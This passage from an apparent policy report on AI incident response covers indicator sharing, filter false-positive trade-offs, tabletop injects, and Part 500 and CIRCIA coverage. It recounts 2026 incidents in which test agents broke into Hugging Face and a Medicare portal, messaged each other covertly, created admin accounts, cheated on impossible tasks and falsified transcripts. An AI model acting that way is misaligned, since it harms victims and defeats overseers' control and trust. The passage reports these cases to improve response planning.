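Even so, the case shows how little of an attack one developer might see. DeepSeek might have seen only a reseller's traffic, while xAI and Zhipu AI would each have seen some of the coding sessions. CrowdStrike could connect this activity because the attacker had left folders of session records open on the internet, a mistake developers cannot count on other attackers to make.

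### Sharing indicators with other developers

South Korea's financial regulator told firms to share the attackers' internet addresses and records of attempted intrusions with government agencies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*. AI developers could search their own logs for the same addresses, but only if someone shares the addresses with them. The relevant developers in this case were competitors based in two rival countries.

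CrowdStrike published its indicators, which lets every defender use them but also shows the attacker what to change. Anthropic's private sharing in 2025 avoided that problem but left out everyone without an agreement. A developer could send indicators to other developers and known victims on the day it finds them, since attackers can replace an internet address in minutes, and then publish them once it has closed the attacker's accounts.

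The developer also has to decide what information to share with rival developers. Addresses, account names and the attacker's standing instructions to the model are usually enough for a rival to find related accounts. Whole conversations might expose an innocent customer's secrets, particularly if the attacker used a stolen API key. Lawyers should agree beforehand on which categories of information can be shared, or the first exchange may take a week.

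### Checking whether the attacker has returned

Banned users often regain access. OpenAI discovered only later that the Tumbler Ridge suspect had opened a second account after her ban. After closing one espionage group's accounts, Anthropic added monitoring to catch related activity. Anthropic also describes an attacker who automatically switched to an AI company's keys after breaking into it.

A plan should schedule searches for the same attacker, perhaps after a day, a week and a month. If the developer finds nothing, the attacker may have stopped or moved to another company's model. The developer can't tell which from its own logs, so before closing the case it should ask its rivals and the victims whether the attacks have continued.

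### What a broad filter costs

Closing accounts stops known attackers. To stop others from copying them, a developer can tighten its safeguards for all users, though this also blocks more innocent customers. Anthropic tightened its safeguards after the GTG-1002 campaign by improving the classifiers that look for cyber misuse.

Suppose a developer handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its new filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of legitimate ones. Each day, it blocks 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 49,995 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. If a person spent two minutes checking each blocked request, the company would need more than 200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

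The result depends heavily on how common misuse is, which the developer can only estimate:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests stopped per day | Harmful requests missed per day | Legitimate requests blocked per day | Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 49,950 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 50 | 49,995 | 53 |
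| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5 | about 50,000 | 526 |

The filter is more useful for spotting suspicious accounts than for judging single requests. If each result were independent, an attacker who sent 100 harmful requests would get about five through, but the other 95 would be blocked and make the account very easy to spot. An ordinary customer who sent 100 requests would have less than a 2 in 10,000 chance of being blocked five or more times. In practice the results are not independent. An attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it, and a hospital's security team may trigger the filter all day.

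The engineers who measure these error rates cannot decide which ones the company should accept. Suppose they also offer a narrower filter that catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate ones. At 1 harmful request in 10,000, the broad filter would stop 150 more harmful requests a day than the narrow one and block about 45,000 more legitimate ones, or 300 for each additional harmful request stopped. That trade-off might be acceptable if the harmful requests could help someone build a biological weapon, but might not be if they were mostly clumsy scams.

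Executives have to choose between the broad and narrow filters because they answer for both the harm and the lost business. They should also consider that wrongly blocked requests will come disproportionately from people who defend computers or study diseases, and that blocking them could leave the public less safe. One compromise is to use the broad filter for new and unverified customers and the narrow filter for customers whose work the company has checked, although anyone who stole a checked customer's key would then get the narrow filter too.

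### Five injects for executives

The fictional developer in these injects sells access to its newest model and has also released an older one for anyone to download.

| Inject | What makes it hard | Decision forced |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday, 10 a.m.** A small accounting firm's account is probing a water company's computers. | Someone may have stolen the firm's key, and investigators want a day to find related accounts. | Block the key now, or watch and for how long |
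| **Tuesday, 2 p.m.** Staff have linked 11 accounts and 40 targets. The model's records claim 12 break-ins, of which staff have confirmed 2. | A warning may be wrong, and it tells the target that the company's product was involved. | Warn 2, 12 or all 40 |
| **Wednesday, 9 a.m.** A rival has found the same internet addresses in its logs and asks for the attacker's conversations. | They contain the accounting firm's data, and the rival might find still more victims. | What to share, and who approves it |
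| **Wednesday, 4 p.m.** Engineers can switch on the broad filter tonight. | It would block about 50,000 legitimate requests a day, including some from the water company's own defenders. | Apply it to everyone, to unverified customers only, or not at all |
| **Friday, 11 a.m.** The attacks resume. The attacker is now running the company's older, downloadable model on his own computers. | The company cannot close an account, filter a request or withdraw the model. | What to do for the targets, and whether to release the next model in the same way |

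On Tuesday afternoon, executives should lean towards warning all 40 targets. An unnecessary warning takes up some hours of a security team's time, but a target that isn't warned may lose its data. The warning should distinguish confirmed break-ins from attempts.

By Friday, none of the company's deployment corrections still work. Officials faced a similar problem in RAND's European exercises when a competitor released an equally capable model. In South Korea, Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security, likewise noted in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) that anyone in the world can download and modify some Chinese models with weak safeguards.

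The company can ask websites to remove the model, which would slow new downloads but not affect existing copies. If it can find out where the attacker rents his computers, it can ask that provider to cut him off. As after a theft of weights, it can also use its own copy to look for flaws, but here it would search the targets' systems, with their permission. Executives who have only practised restricting access may spend much of the session looking for a way to shut off the attacker's copy, which the company cannot do itself. The facilitator should give them a few minutes, then ask who is calling the water company.

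## When the developer finds the danger in its own models

An AI emergency can start with a developer's own model, without a thief or a malicious customer. Tests may show that a new model has a dangerous ability, or staff may discover that a model has already done something nobody permitted. OpenAI faced both in the summer of 2026. In July it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August it found that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached OpenAI's highest level for cyber capability.

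The two situations are connected because testing a dangerous ability gives a model the chance to use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a routine test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability.

### Confirming a dangerous result

A high test score can mislead if the model saw the answers in training or cheated, so the developer has to repeat the test in another form. It also needs a definition of the dangerous capability to judge the result against. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the "Critical" level. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

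Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was already selling, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

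OpenAI restricted Astra before finishing this work. The company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, announced this the next day, and confirmed the level on 1 September. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff would have used the model under weaker controls for another 25 days. A response plan should therefore require less evidence to restrict a model than to declare it dangerous.

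Someone also has to approve the confirmation tests, because they can cause the harm they are meant to measure. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the attack. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. Before a retest, staff should remove tasks that may be impossible, or let the model stop and report that it is stuck.

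### Restricting access inside the company

Many people at a developer may be using an unreleased model, including engineers who write code with it. From 7 August, OpenAI required controls for work on Astra, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. The company also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and alert security staff to risky behaviour.

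Executives have to decide who gets access back first. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research, which makes sense because those teams need the model to find out how dangerous it is. OpenAI estimates that one of the precautions, monitoring, adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

### Checking the models already on sale

A new test may reveal an ability or habit that older models share. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

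OpenAI therefore had a model on sale that often went beyond what it was allowed to do when nothing restrained it. OpenAI says customers do not get the unrestrained version. It found that a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but business customers often connect a model to their own software and write their own instructions. A developer should repeat the test under those conditions before deciding that the older model needs no action.

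### Deciding on training and release

The developer has to decide separately whether to keep training the model, whether to train its successors and whether to sell it. OpenAI made all three decisions about Astra within a month.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Days since 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | Announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level; pauses Astra work that does not meet the new controls | 0 |
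| **18 August** | Keeps its largest planned training run on hold | 11 |
| **28 August** | Restarts that run | 21 |
| **1 September** | Confirms the Critical level and judges the safeguards good enough for release | 25 |
| **3 September** | Begins a limited release | 27 |

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Confirmation did not raise the security standard, because OpenAI had applied its strictest security rules to Astra since August in case it was Critical. One weakness is that OpenAI set the conditions for restarting, described them publicly only in general terms, and judged for itself whether it had met them.

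For the release, OpenAI relied on better safeguards and narrower access. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the remaining 8.5%. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Two days later OpenAI began supplying the model to selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

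In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the previous version of Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it respected such limits. A developer cannot assume that a successor will behave as well as the version before it, even if the two share a name.

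Cancelling a release protects customers, but it does not make the model safe to use inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to sell.

### Telling authorities without spreading the method

A developer should tell officials enough to judge the danger without giving more people the means to cause it. A first notice can cover which model is affected, what the tests suggest, how sure the staff are, who can use the model and what the company has restricted. It does not need to include prompts or attack code. Officials can check the finding by testing the model under controlled conditions. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra.

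The owners of vulnerable software need the technical details to fix the flaws. OpenAI was privately reporting the two new flaws from its second test to the maintainers of the affected software. A dangerous biological ability is harder to report, because nobody can issue a fix, and even naming the step that the model helped with might guide someone trying to cause harm.

Defenders can learn from an announcement like OpenAI's that more capable attackers may be coming, but thieves can also use it to identify which model is worth stealing. The company should tighten its protection of the weights before it publishes anything.

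### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

A developer whose model has acted without permission may have missed earlier signs. OpenAI says it missed several. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting internet access that its task did not allow. The people who later handled the incident did not know about the board or understand its importance.

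The next warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

By Sunday 5 July, the agents had used the package store so heavily that it had crashed. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. They also told the supplier about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet.

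On 5 July the responders closed the route the intruder had used and restored the service, as a good security team would after an ordinary break-in. But the intrusion came from OpenAI's own test, which the company then restarted with much the same models and tasks. Somebody also needed to ask why the agents were looking for a way out. Skryabina and colleagues use the term "single-loop learning" for a response that stops at the repair.

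OpenAI doesn't name who approved the restart. A plan could require the approver to be outside the team running the test and to read every earlier alert about it. Under that rule, the approver on 7 July would have read about the message board.

### From the alert to the phone call

Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including earlier steps on other companies' computers. According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

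On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in the package store. Staff linked it to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It also told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's server names had turned up in Hugging Face's own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail because OpenAI discovered its responsibility while trying to help.

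After OpenAI connected the two events, it told Hugging Face the same day and quickly made its role public, on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

OpenAI could have connected the two incidents sooner. On 16 July Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents that appeared to run on software for security research, and OpenAI had dealt with misbehaving agents from a security test 11 days earlier. A useful rule would be for every developer to search its own logs on the day another organisation reports an attack by unidentified AI agents. The search might take a few hours and would usually find nothing.

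All three alerts that reached OpenAI's responders (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came on a weekend. An exercise that starts on a Tuesday morning with everybody in the room would not test how a company handles a weekend alert.

### How long containment took

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents in the tests stole credentials, read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine that supported OpenAI's research. OpenAI later adopted a rule that pauses runs if a severe alert is not dismissed within 30 minutes. If that rule had applied and this alert had counted as severe, the pause would have come at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

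The rest of the containment took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the model had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym completely and cut most of the research computers' access to the internet. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving the responsible model family and locked its weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

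That last discovery came ten days after the alert. A developer may keep many saved versions of a model, and it cannot shut down a copy it has forgotten. The plan should include an up-to-date list of where each version is running, and staff can test the list in an exercise by trying to find every copy of one model within an hour.

### What Hugging Face had to do

Hugging Face had to respond without knowing who was attacking it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. An AI system that sorts security alerts had helped detect the intrusion.

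Hugging Face's investigators then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, which they ran on their own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before an incident.

A frontier developer should also plan how to help the victim if its own model causes damage. It could offer the victim's investigators a supervised account with the relevant filters switched off. It could also send them its records of what the agents did, so they wouldn't have to reconstruct thousands of actions from traces.

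Those records need checking too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined agents' transcripts and found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them, trying to make it look as if they had run a different command. Investigators should compare a model's transcript with records that the model could not change, such as the victim's logs.

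### Pausing and restarting training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI also paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered training of the latest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's. OpenAI has not published the exact dates. It kept the largest planned run on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after the alert, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

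A gradual restart is safer than bringing everything back at once, because a mistake affects only one piece of work, which staff can watch closely. It also differs sharply from the restart on 7 July. But a pause helps only if the company uses it to fix something. OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen isolation, test its defences and extend its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that a temporary pause might not be enough. It quoted Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought.

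### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the intrusion partly to training that rewarded persistence and clever cheating, and partly to gaps in its safeguards. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that is true, it is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch something new, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring.

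The company is less clear about the human failures. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post on the same day that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took the harsher view that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI says escalation was slow because the agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. It is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its response plan. The procedure will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run, who tells the people affected and who approves a restart. These additions are sensible, but OpenAI needed most of them by 27 June.

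The main independent account comes from Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

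OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, though they write that they noted any important removals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the review period, but almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. The public therefore has independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but depends largely on OpenAI for information about how its staff responded.

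One reader objected to these terms in a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies refuse. METR's request is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants developers to record such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

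The investigators said they moved carefully because OpenAI had invited them in voluntarily, and they worried that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from doing the same. A legal requirement to admit investigators would reduce that problem, since companies could not avoid scrutiny by refusing.

Some researchers doubt OpenAI's emphasis on containment. They told Axios, for the September 2026 article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI partly agrees, since its plan also includes training models to stop when a task is impossible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

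### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI was much slower to notify the Australian government about another incident. In June, an agent in an internal test was looking for information on public spending on medicines. When a Medicare statistics website refused some of its requests, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

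OpenAI found the activity in August, during a wider review of misbehaviour that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the access between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, which was still 18 June in San Francisco. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. It emailed the government at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, about 83 days after the access. (Counting from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

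Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it told the government was unacceptable. OpenAI had sent the email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws instead of contacting officials directly, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts".

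OpenAI had some reason to check before reporting. The access was two months old and the harm appeared small, so a few days of checking would have made little difference. A hasty report might also have been wrong. Three other Australian websites were on the initial list, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agents' activity on them was normal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

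But at least 29 days is a long time to validate one incident, and only the Australian government could check its own systems. Its computers had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese said the official investigation would also examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Old logs may disappear while a developer investigates. OpenAI could have told officials in August that an agent might have entered the site on a certain date, asked them to preserve their records, and sent the details later.

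The government then took two weeks to tell the public, and set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. A developer that discovers an old incident should expect its delay to attract as much criticism as the incident. Its contact list should include the national cybersecurity agency of each country where it has many users, with a staffed phone number for each.

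### Breaches during misconfigured tests

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as the blog Hyrax (2026) noted. Anthropic announced this on 30 July, and the incidents came from misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

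Meta disclosed around early August that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls*, a news article on US Rep. Ted Lieu's website, reports that Meta blamed an independent testing company for setting up the test incorrectly. That explains how the model got online but not why it attacked a system it had no permission to touch, and Meta is responsible for that second problem.

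Government testers have seen such behaviour too. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, Axios reported. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most of the 19 actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

When an outside company runs the test, the developer may not have the logs or be able to stop the model quickly. The contract should name who can end a test at any hour, require the tester to report unexpected behaviour the same day, and specify which company contacts a victim. Without that last term, each may assume the other has called. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work, which would help prevent incidents but would not settle these responsibilities.

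### Response times compared

The table uses UTC dates for Hugging Face and Australian dates for Medicare.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and three organisations | Meta and an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First access to the victim's systems** | 11 July | 19 June | April or later | Unknown |
| **Developer detected it** | 19 July, after warnings from late May | By 12 August | Unknown | Unknown |
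| **Access to detection** | 8 days | Up to 54 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Detection to first shutdown** | 5.5 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Detection to telling the victim** | 1 day | At least 29 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Access to telling the victim** | 9 days | 83 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Public disclosure** | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the government | 30 July | Around early August |

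OpenAI's two cases differ most in how long it took to tell the victim after detection. Investigators in the Hugging Face case had found live credentials, which gave them an urgent reason to notify the victim, but nothing in the Medicare case forced anyone to do so. A plan can create that pressure by setting a fixed deadline for notification, such as 48 hours after the first credible sign that a model entered someone else's system, whatever the law requires.

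The unknown entries also make the comparison unfair. OpenAI looks slow partly because it published a detailed timeline, whereas critics can't measure how long a company took if it publishes nothing. Developers could fix this by all publishing the same few dates after every incident.

### Five injects for executives

In these injects, a fictional developer makes both kinds of discovery. The injects differ from the real cases so that executives cannot simply repeat what OpenAI did.

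| Inject | What makes it hard | Decision forced |
|---|---|---|
| **Saturday, 11 p.m.** Agents in a hacking test are leaving each other notes. The engineer on call wants to let the test finish. | Nobody has found any damage, and stopping would waste a week's work. | Whether to stop the test, and who may overrule the engineer |
| **Thursday, 8 p.m.** Staff cannot rule out the highest danger level for an unreleased model. | Confirming it means running the model for three weeks with its safeguards off. | What to restrict tonight, and whether to approve the tests |
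| **Sunday, 6 a.m.** Files from a test contain another company's passwords. That company announced a break-in on Thursday. | The link is unproven, and the lawyers want to wait until Monday. | Who calls the company, and what to tell it |
| **Wednesday, 3 p.m.** Old logs suggest that an agent entered a foreign government's website two months ago. | Investigators want four weeks to be sure, and nobody knows whom to contact. | Tell the government now, or wait |
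| **Five weeks later.** The research director asks to restart the largest training run. | The new controls passed their tests, but staff found a forgotten copy of the model running yesterday. | Restart, restart in part or keep waiting |

On Saturday night, executives should favour stopping the test, because a week's work is a small loss and the engineer may not know about earlier warnings. The facilitator can prepare one such warning, such as a report from another team a month before, and reveal it only if somebody asks whether this has happened already.

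The company should make the Sunday call without waiting for the lawyers. The caller can say that the company has found the passwords and does not yet know how they got there. This admits nothing beyond the facts and lets the other company cancel the passwords. On Wednesday, a short warning is again better than a complete report a month later, but the executives may find that the plan lists no contact in that country.

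The decision to restart is the hardest to score. Executives who refuse until they are certain may never restart, and the forgotten copy might be harmless. But its existence proves that the company's list of running models was wrong, and the case for restarting probably relied on that list. A reasonable group could approve a small, closely monitored run while staff search for other copies. It should also record who approved the run, so that staff know whom to call if another problem arises on a weekend night.

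## Where cybersecurity rules fit AI incidents and where they do not

If lawmakers want frontier developers to have response plans, the obvious existing rule to copy is New York's Part 500, because it requires a written plan and a yearly test, and the department that enforces it also has a role in overseeing AI developers. A word-for-word copy would work fairly well for the theft of model weights, but it would do very little about a dangerous capability found in testing and nothing about a harmful model that anyone can download.

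### What the rule covers

Part 500 applies only to companies with a New York financial licence, so training AI models alone does not bring a company under it. To test the wording, suppose a frontier developer holds such a licence.

The New York State Department of Financial Services defines a cybersecurity event as any action or attempt, even a failed one, "to gain unauthorized access to, disrupt or misuse" an information system or its contents. An information system is roughly any organised set of electronic resources for handling information, which includes the computers that run a model. The definition does not specify who must act or who must own the system, so an action by an AI agent could count, whoever owns the system involved.

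Section 500.16 is narrower, requiring response plans to cover only events that materially affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability of the covered entity's information systems", or some part of the company's business. An attack on somebody else's computers can therefore be a cybersecurity event that the plan does not have to cover.

The duty to notify the department within 72 hours is narrower still. The event must have occurred at the company, an affiliate or a supplier that handles its non-public information, and it must meet one of three conditions:

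- it affects the company and obliges it to notify some other government or supervisory body
- it is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the company's normal operations
- it puts ransomware on a material part of the company's systems

### Five cases under Part 500

Stealing a model's weights is a cybersecurity event because the thief gains unauthorised access to stored information, and the plan has to cover it because it damages confidentiality. It is less certain that the theft triggers the 72-hour notice, because the developer's systems keep working and there is no ransomware. The company could argue that its "normal operations" are unharmed even though it has lost sole control of its main product. The notice would then depend on whether another law already requires a report. The state AI laws don't require one until somebody is hurt, and the EU's five-day deadline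 for reporting weight theft comes from a voluntary code. A careful lawyer would probably notify the department anyway.

If the developer paid the thief to keep the weights private, its duty would be much clearer. It would have to tell the department within 24 hours of paying, and explain within 30 days why it paid and which alternatives it considered.

**Misuse by a paying customer.** Suppose a customer with a valid account uses the model to break into a water company. The break-in is a cybersecurity event because the definition covers anyone's system. The developer, however, has lost no data and its service is running normally, so on a natural reading section 500.16 does not require the plan to cover the break-in. The department could reply that another section requires licensed companies to respond to the events they detect and "mitigate any negative effects". But that section also describes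 the purpose of the whole programme as protecting the company's own systems and information, which weakens the reply.

**A dangerous capability found in testing** is not a cybersecurity event, because the staff had permission to run the test and nobody attempted to break into, disrupt or misuse anything. The nearest duty is in section 500.9, which requires a company to update its risk assessment whenever a change in technology materially changes its cyber risk. The definition of a risk assessment includes risks to other organisations and to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that it could not rule out its highest danger level for Astra would plausibly have required an update. The company would have had to write the danger down, but the rule would have set no deadline for restricting the model.

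When a developer's agent enters another company's systems, that is clearly a cybersecurity event, but the developer's duty depends on how the agent got there. Before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, they had broken into OpenAI's own package store, so a plan under Section 500.16 would have had to cover that intrusion. In the Medicare case, the agent bypassed a block on a public website, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it damaged OpenAI's systems. Section 500.16 would probably not have applied, because it depends on damage to the developer's network, which is a poor guide to what happened to the victim.

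Someone who downloads a published model has permission to do so. If that person later uses it to attack a bank, the event occurs at the bank, so the developer would have no duty under section 500.16, even if it held a licence and knew about the attack.

| Case | Cybersecurity event? | Does a duty to respond start for the developer? | Does one start for anyone else? | Does the prescribed response help? |
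|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen weights** | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Partly. It can stop the copying, but cannot recover what has gone. |
| **Misuse by a paying customer** | Yes, at the target | Probably not | The target, if licensed | A little. Logs help to find linked accounts. |
| **Dangerous capability found in testing** | No | No, only an updated risk assessment | No | A little. The plan names who decides. |
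| **Agent enters another company's systems** | Yes | Only if it also harmed the developer's own systems | The target, if licensed | Partly. It stops the agent, but does not require a call to the victim. |
| **Downloadable model** | Yes, once someone attacks with it | No | The target, if licensed | It helps the target, but the developer has nothing to contain. |

### Developers as suppliers to banks

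In May 2026 the department issued advisories that treat frontier AI as a threat to banks. A bank facing that threat is defending its own systems against an attacker, which is the situation Part 500 was written for. The rule fits whether the attacker types the commands or has a model do it. A bank could reasonably use the advisories to update its risk assessment or to design an exercise around a faster attack.

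Warnings to banks about AI are much less useful to a frontier developer than to a bank, because the developer has to decide what to do when its own model is the threat. They are also poor evidence that Part 500 already covers developers, because they are addressed to banks, not AI companies.

Banks can pass some duties on to developers by contract. A licensed company, such as a bank, must have a security policy for suppliers that can see its non-public information, including a developer whose model processes its customer records. Where they apply, the policy must include guidelines on the notice a supplier gives when an event directly affects the company's systems or data. A developer might therefore have to tell a bank that its customers' records had leaked, but it would not have to reveal that it had trained a model capable of breaking into banks unless the bank had negotiated for that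 separately.

### The federal rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in important sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA once its detailed rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

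The final text is unpublished and may differ from the 2024 proposal, so the results below apply only to the proposal. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, suggest that CISA's June meetings offer clues to how it will settle the main disputes.

The proposal generally covers companies above a small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so a large developer would probably be covered. It would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred.

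The incident must first be something that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it, a definition quoted in King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. It must then have one of four effects on the reporting company:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
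- a disruption of its business
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised supplier

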